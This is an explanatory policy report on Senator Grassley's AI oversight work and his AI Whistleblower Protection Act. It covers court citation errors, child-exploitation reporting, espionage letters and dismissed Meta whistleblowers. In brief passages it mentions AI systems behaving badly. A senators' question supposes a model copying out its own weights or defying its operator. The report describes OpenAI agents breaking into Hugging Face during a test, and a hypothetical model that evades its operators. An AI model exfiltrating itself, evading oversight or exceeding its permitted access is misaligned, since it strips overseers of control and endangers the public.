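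Grassley wanted permanent rules. In a Senate speech that October, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he warned that Congress would step in if the courts did not act. He pointed out that the errors were found in cases where the parties could afford good lawyers. Someone too poor to hire one might have lost because of an invented quotation and never found out.

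In February 2026, Grassley took up a similar lapse in the executive branch. Politico had reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Grassley (2026) requested the documents and the findings of an internal review, and asked whether anyone had told OpenAI to delete the files.

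### Child exploitation reports from xAI and Amazon

Federal law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In March 2026 the centre told Grassley that millions of these reports lacked the details police needed to find a suspect or a victim. In April he wrote to the eight companies that had sent 81 per cent of the 2025 reports. One was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok.

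xAI had filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. Police could not initially use over 90 per cent of them because they contained so little about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC met xAI's staff about the problem and eventually appealed over their heads to X Corp., the company behind Musk's social network. In his letter to Musk of 8 April, Grassley (2026) asked what feedback xAI had received from the centre and what it had changed as a result. He also asked how the company was improving its reports in 2026, particularly the information about users' locations.

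Wifredo Fernández, an xAI government affairs executive, replied on 22 April, the day the answer was due. Fernández (2026) wrote that xAI had met NCMEC promptly after hearing its criticisms in late 2025, and had resubmitted fuller reports on 28,255 users by 10 January. He said every report since the start of 2026 had included names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers where xAI had them, along with data that helped police locate users. He did not mention the appeal to X Corp.

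In August, NCMEC wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting after Grassley approached them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) then listed the changes, including xAI's resubmitted reports. But xAI had finished resubmitting them nearly two months before Grassley first wrote to NCMEC. He may have a better claim to credit for another listed change, the addition of the prompts that users typed to generate images, which Fernández had not mentioned in April.

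Amazon's response is clearer evidence that the inquiry mattered. Its AI division had sent 1.1 million reports in 2025, and police could act on none of them. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company deliberately built its detection system not to keep information about the material or the user. Amazon then had people review the reports and found that 99.6 per cent were false alarms and only 4,376 contained confirmed abuse material. It withdrew the false reports, and people now check what the system finds before Amazon reports it.

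NCMEC had counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI, but Amazon's review showed that nearly three-quarters of them were Amazon's false alarms. The remaining 400,000 or so still included more than 30,000 about users who had uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to make abuse images.

### Chinese espionage

On 29 April 2026, Grassley and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese spying. The recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and two younger companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Earlier that year, a jury had convicted a Chinese former Google employee of stealing information about its AI work. The senators also cited a 2025 report that found the leading AI developers vulnerable to Chinese intelligence.

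The senators were especially worried about model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The letter, which Senator Jim Banks's office published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), contained nine questions. The senators asked how each company vetted and monitored its staff, how many people had access to the weights, and whether the company believed it could keep them from Chinese spies. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and which jobs were closed to them. A headcount by nationality does little to identify spies, and it could encourage a company to treat all the Chinese nationals it employs as suspects.

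After asking about human spies, the senators used their eighth question to ask whether a company would tell the government if one of its AI models tried to copy out its own weights, send sensitive information to China, or otherwise defy its operator in a way that threatened national security. AI researchers call this danger loss of control. The senators did not ask how companies would prevent or stop such behaviour.

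Answers were due on 26 May, and it is unclear how many companies replied. That July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a Senate investigation by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who leads a Homeland Security subcommittee, rather than by Grassley.

### Two dismissed Meta employees

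The monitoring that companies use to find spies can also find whistleblowers. Grassley encountered that problem in July 2026, when Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge told his office that Meta had dismissed them for cooperating with Congress. They were among six whistleblowers who had supplied information for a Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2025 on child safety at Meta, including in virtual reality. Two of the six testified publicly, while DeFriez and Sevedge stayed anonymous. DeFriez and Sevedge said that Meta had consistently rated their work exemplary, and that managers had told them to avoid research that might make the company liable under children's privacy law.

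Grassley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and three other Meta executives on 22 July, asking them to explain the dismissals and say whether Meta had ever dismissed anyone for giving information to Congress. He also cited a news report that Meta had created a team to "hunt for insider threats". Three months earlier, he and Banks had asked Meta how it detected such threats. The two positions are compatible, because copying model weights for China is a crime, unlike telling Congress about a danger to children. But he did not ask in either letter how Meta kept its search for spies from exposing whistleblowers.

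He also raised an allegation by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical book about the company, that Meta sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales. Grassley had first written to Meta about her in April 2025. In requests much like those he had sent OpenAI, he asked how many employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities or Congress, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. Fifteen months later Meta still had not fully answered, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). He repeated the request in his July letter without mentioning a subpoena.

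Meta had until 4 August to send its new answers, and it is unclear whether it met the deadline. The letter concerned social media and virtual reality, not AI, but Meta also develops AI, and employees there who are thinking of going to Congress have reason to care what happened to DeFriez and Sevedge.

### His views on AI

Grassley presents his AI work as an extension of his work on whistleblowers. In an interview published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office (2025), he said AI whistleblowers had come to him and said that "things aren't right". He wanted transparency in the industry "before it's too late", though he did not say what he feared would happen. He also said he supported free enterprise and saw the government as its referee. He said companies could keep their NDAs and confidential information so long as people who saw wrongdoing could report it safely.

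Grassley called AI "powerful – and potentially dangerous" in his speech about the courts, but he was talking about judges relying on it. In the espionage letter, he and Banks wrote that advanced AI may define this century and that the United States must keep its lead. He did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe in these statements or say whether companies should slow down. The word "catastrophic" appears in his letter to Altman only in quotations about OpenAI's safety commitments.

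Grassley has no known public position on whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 he was one of 99 senators who voted to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. That vote reveals little about his views, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief Senate advocate, voted the same way. The question returned in September 2026 with a draft Senate bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

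## What would his AI Whistleblower Protection Act do, and where does it stand?

Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would bar employers from punishing people who report AI dangers, security lapses or lawbreaking to the government or to their own managers. It would not set safety standards or create a regulator. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Grassley had proposed attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which was its best remaining chance of passing.

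### What a worker could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, obtain AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time of the lapse. An engineer could therefore report that a company kept the weights of its newest model on a poorly guarded server, but might not be protected if the model were several years old.

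An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law or regulation in the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure breaks no law.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which that matters. A company's routine tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who told a government agency might lose their job and have no legal remedy. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*,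 California's main whistleblower statute would not help, because it protects only reports of lawbreaking.

A similar case nearly arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government might have had no protection.

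The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the 1989 law for federal employees, so judges have had decades to interpret them. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe before speaking up, but Bullock and Arnold expect the wording to exclude highly speculative fears. An engineer's claim would probably be weak if it rested on a worry that AI in general might one day escape human control, but much stronger if it rested on test results showing that a particular model evaded its operators. The engineer would not have to be right in either case, since the bill also protects reports of what a worker "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation.

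California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets a much higher threshold. It protects reports of danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A model that could help criminals shut down one hospital's computers might meet Grassley's test but fall well short of California's. Sayidali and colleagues also rank Grassley's bill above the whistleblower section of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House proposal. They say the "defining feature" of Grassley's bill is that it protects people who report dangers that break no law.

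### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of businesses of any size that develop or use AI. A nurse who reported that a hospital was ignoring dangerous errors by an AI diagnostic system could qualify, as could a researcher at OpenAI.

These workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations that follow from such reports.

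The list does not include journalists, campaign groups or the public. The employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 would have had no protection under the bill for publishing it, though they could have taken the same concerns to Congress. Bullock and Arnold think the limit is sensible, because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. They call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law, but the 1989 Act already protects federal employees who go to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal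 who had told a reporter about cuts to the marshals' missions. Grassley's bill therefore gives AI workers fewer protected ways to report a danger than federal employees already have.

### How a worker would enforce it

A worker who suffered retaliation would proceed as follows:

1. The worker complains to the Labor Department, under a procedure that Congress created for airline workers in 2000. The burden of proof is much the same as in the 1989 Act: once the worker shows that the report was a contributing factor, the employer needs clear and convincing evidence to win. If an initial investigation supports the worker, the department can order the employer to take them back while the case continues.
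2. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can have a jury trial.
3. A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

No contract could take these rights away. An employer also could not make the worker go through private arbitration before using them.

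Suppose an engineer earning $400,000 a year is fired for warning a senator about a dangerous model, and she wins her case nine months later. She has lost $300,000 in pay. Under the bill, the company would have to pay her double that, $600,000, plus interest and her legal fees, and give her back her old job. Courts usually subtract what a worker has earned elsewhere, so if she had taken a $300,000-a-year job after three months, her lost pay would be $150,000 and the doubled amount $300,000.

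A whistleblower would need to act quickly. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the time limit for a claim as at least three years, but the bill sets that limit for going to court. The whistleblower must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation statute whose procedures the bill adopts allows only 90 days for that. The bill doesn't clearly replace the 90-day deadline, so someone who waited a year might be too late despite the longer limit.

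The bill could also lead to a dispute about the burden of proof. It expressly applies the aviation test to complaints before the Labor Department but not to lawsuits, whereas the 2002 law on shareholder fraud expressly applies it to lawsuits too. An employer could therefore argue that a worker who sues has to meet a harder test. Congress could remove both doubts by adding a sentence or two.

### Support from both parties

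Grassley's main argument for the bill is that companies should not be able to use contracts to keep evidence from Congress. In a June 2025 interview quoted by his office, he called such agreements "a violation of free speech" and a way of covering up wrongdoing. He described whistleblowers as "patriotic Americans" who may not think of themselves as whistleblowers. In his announcement of the bill on Capitol Releases, he also argued that insiders help Congress keep up with a fast-moving industry.

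Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz. Another Democrat has since signed on, according to AIP's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025).

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House on the same day. Obernolte also led the House's attempt to stop states from regulating AI. His sponsorship suggests that the bill can win support from people who oppose most other AI legislation, probably because it only requires companies not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

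Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a joint letter in June 2025. They included the National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project and the Secure AI Project, according to Grassley's office. Bullock and Arnold noted that month that industry had not substantially opposed the bill. They added that Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who favours light regulation, had reacted well to the whistleblower provisions in SB 53.

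### Gaps and objections

Most published criticism comes from people who want Congress to pass a stronger version. Gitau and colleagues object most to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They fear that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that the company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence.

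The reasonable-belief rule partly answers this objection, since a worker could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. But it does not help much with a first warning. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger and is fired the same day, the company has had no time to respond, so she may have no failure to report. The company could then argue that the bill did not yet apply. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this problem and bring the bill closer to the 1989 Act.

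In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues focused on three other gaps in the bill, the first being contracts that silence employees. The bill would stop a company from using an NDA to defeat a protected report, but would not stop it from asking workers to sign one that appeared to forbid such reports. Employees who believed the contract would stay silent, and the company would face no penalty. An SEC rule already prohibits impeding reports to the agency, and was the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. Grassley's anti-gag rule for federal agencies goes further than his AI bill because it requires NDAs to state that employees can still report wrongdoing.

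The bill would also leave outside testers only partly protected. AI companies often let independent organisations examine a model before its release, sometimes without paying them. The bill would bar a tester's own organisation from punishing them for reporting a danger. It would not stop the AI company from ending the tester's access, because the company does not pay the tester and so is not their employer under the bill.

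The third gap is that the bill requires double back pay but does not mention equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked almost $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let a worker recover vested shares, but say the law on unvested shares is unsettled. They cite self-reported figures in which an Anthropic engineer's median pay is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. A remedy based on salary alone could leave out much of such an employee's loss.

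Gitau and colleagues propose several further changes:

| Problem in the bill | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| It covers breaches of federal law but not of state AI laws | Protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law |
| It does not mention immigration status | Treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the worker stay for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending |
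| It contains no fines | Fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, and individuals up to $10,000, for each violation |
| A worker may struggle to prove why an employer dismissed them | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report, unless it can show otherwise |
| It does not protect a worker who refuses an unlawful order | Protect refusal if the worker reasonably believes that the order is illegal |

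The visa problem is probably the most urgent of these. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for foreign engineers, generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. The bill lets workers go to court only after 180 days, so an engineer with a strong case could have to leave before a judge saw it.

The fines are a harder choice. Gitau and colleagues argue that a $600,000 award means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. Under their proposal, a company with $5 billion in revenue could face a $50 million fine. A fine that large would matter to the company, but it might also provoke the industry opposition that the bill has largely avoided.

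In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin says the bill should protect workers who report companies for breaking their own safety rules, such as by rushing tests. A broken rule is more definite than a danger, so it would be easier to report, but the change might also encourage companies to write vaguer rules. She also notes that the bill offers no rewards. The False Claims Act pays rewards out of recovered money, but a warning about a dangerous model may recover none, so Congress would have to fund rewards another way.

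Employers have better grounds to complain that the bill is too broad. It covers any breach of federal law "related to" the use of AI, which could include a minor tax error by a shop that does its accounts with a chatbot. A shop assistant facing dismissal for poor performance could report the error and then claim retaliation. The employer could defend itself with good records of the poor performance, but it would have to pay for lawyers. If a complaint is frivolous, the aviation procedure lets the Labor Department charge the worker up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees, but that is unlikely to cover them. Congress could limit the bill to serious violations or to companies that develop advanced AI, though the second limit would exclude the nurse as well as the shop assistant.

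### From committee to the defence bill

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee because the bill deals with employment. Grassley does not chair that committee, so he could not schedule a vote on his bill. The House sent Obernolte's version to its Education and Workforce Committee. A year later, neither chamber had passed the bill, and Grassley looked for another way to advance it.

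On 24 June 2026 he and Coons submitted amendment SA 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's version of the NDAA. Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than six decades, so senators try to attach many other measures to it. The Congressional Record (2026) lists 541 amendments for that day. It records that the Senate ordered SA 6115 "to lie on the table", which means that senators had neither approved nor rejected it and could take it up later.

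Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as "nearly identical" to the bill. They also write that it strengthens the bill by covering contractors as well as employees, but the 2025 bill already covers both. A month earlier, Gitau and colleagues had credited the original bill with protecting contractors, in an analysis that Sayidali and both colleagues had also worked on.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment may not need a separate vote, because Senate leaders can put uncontroversial amendments into a single package, and negotiators from the two chambers can add provisions when they write the final text. By custom, though, they first consult the committees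 responsible for the subject, so the labour committees that had not advanced Grassley's bill could still keep it out of the NDAA.

Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it was unclear whether the final version would include the whistleblower protections. If Congress does not pass them in that bill or separately, S. 1792 and its House companion will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill in a Senate under Democratic control.
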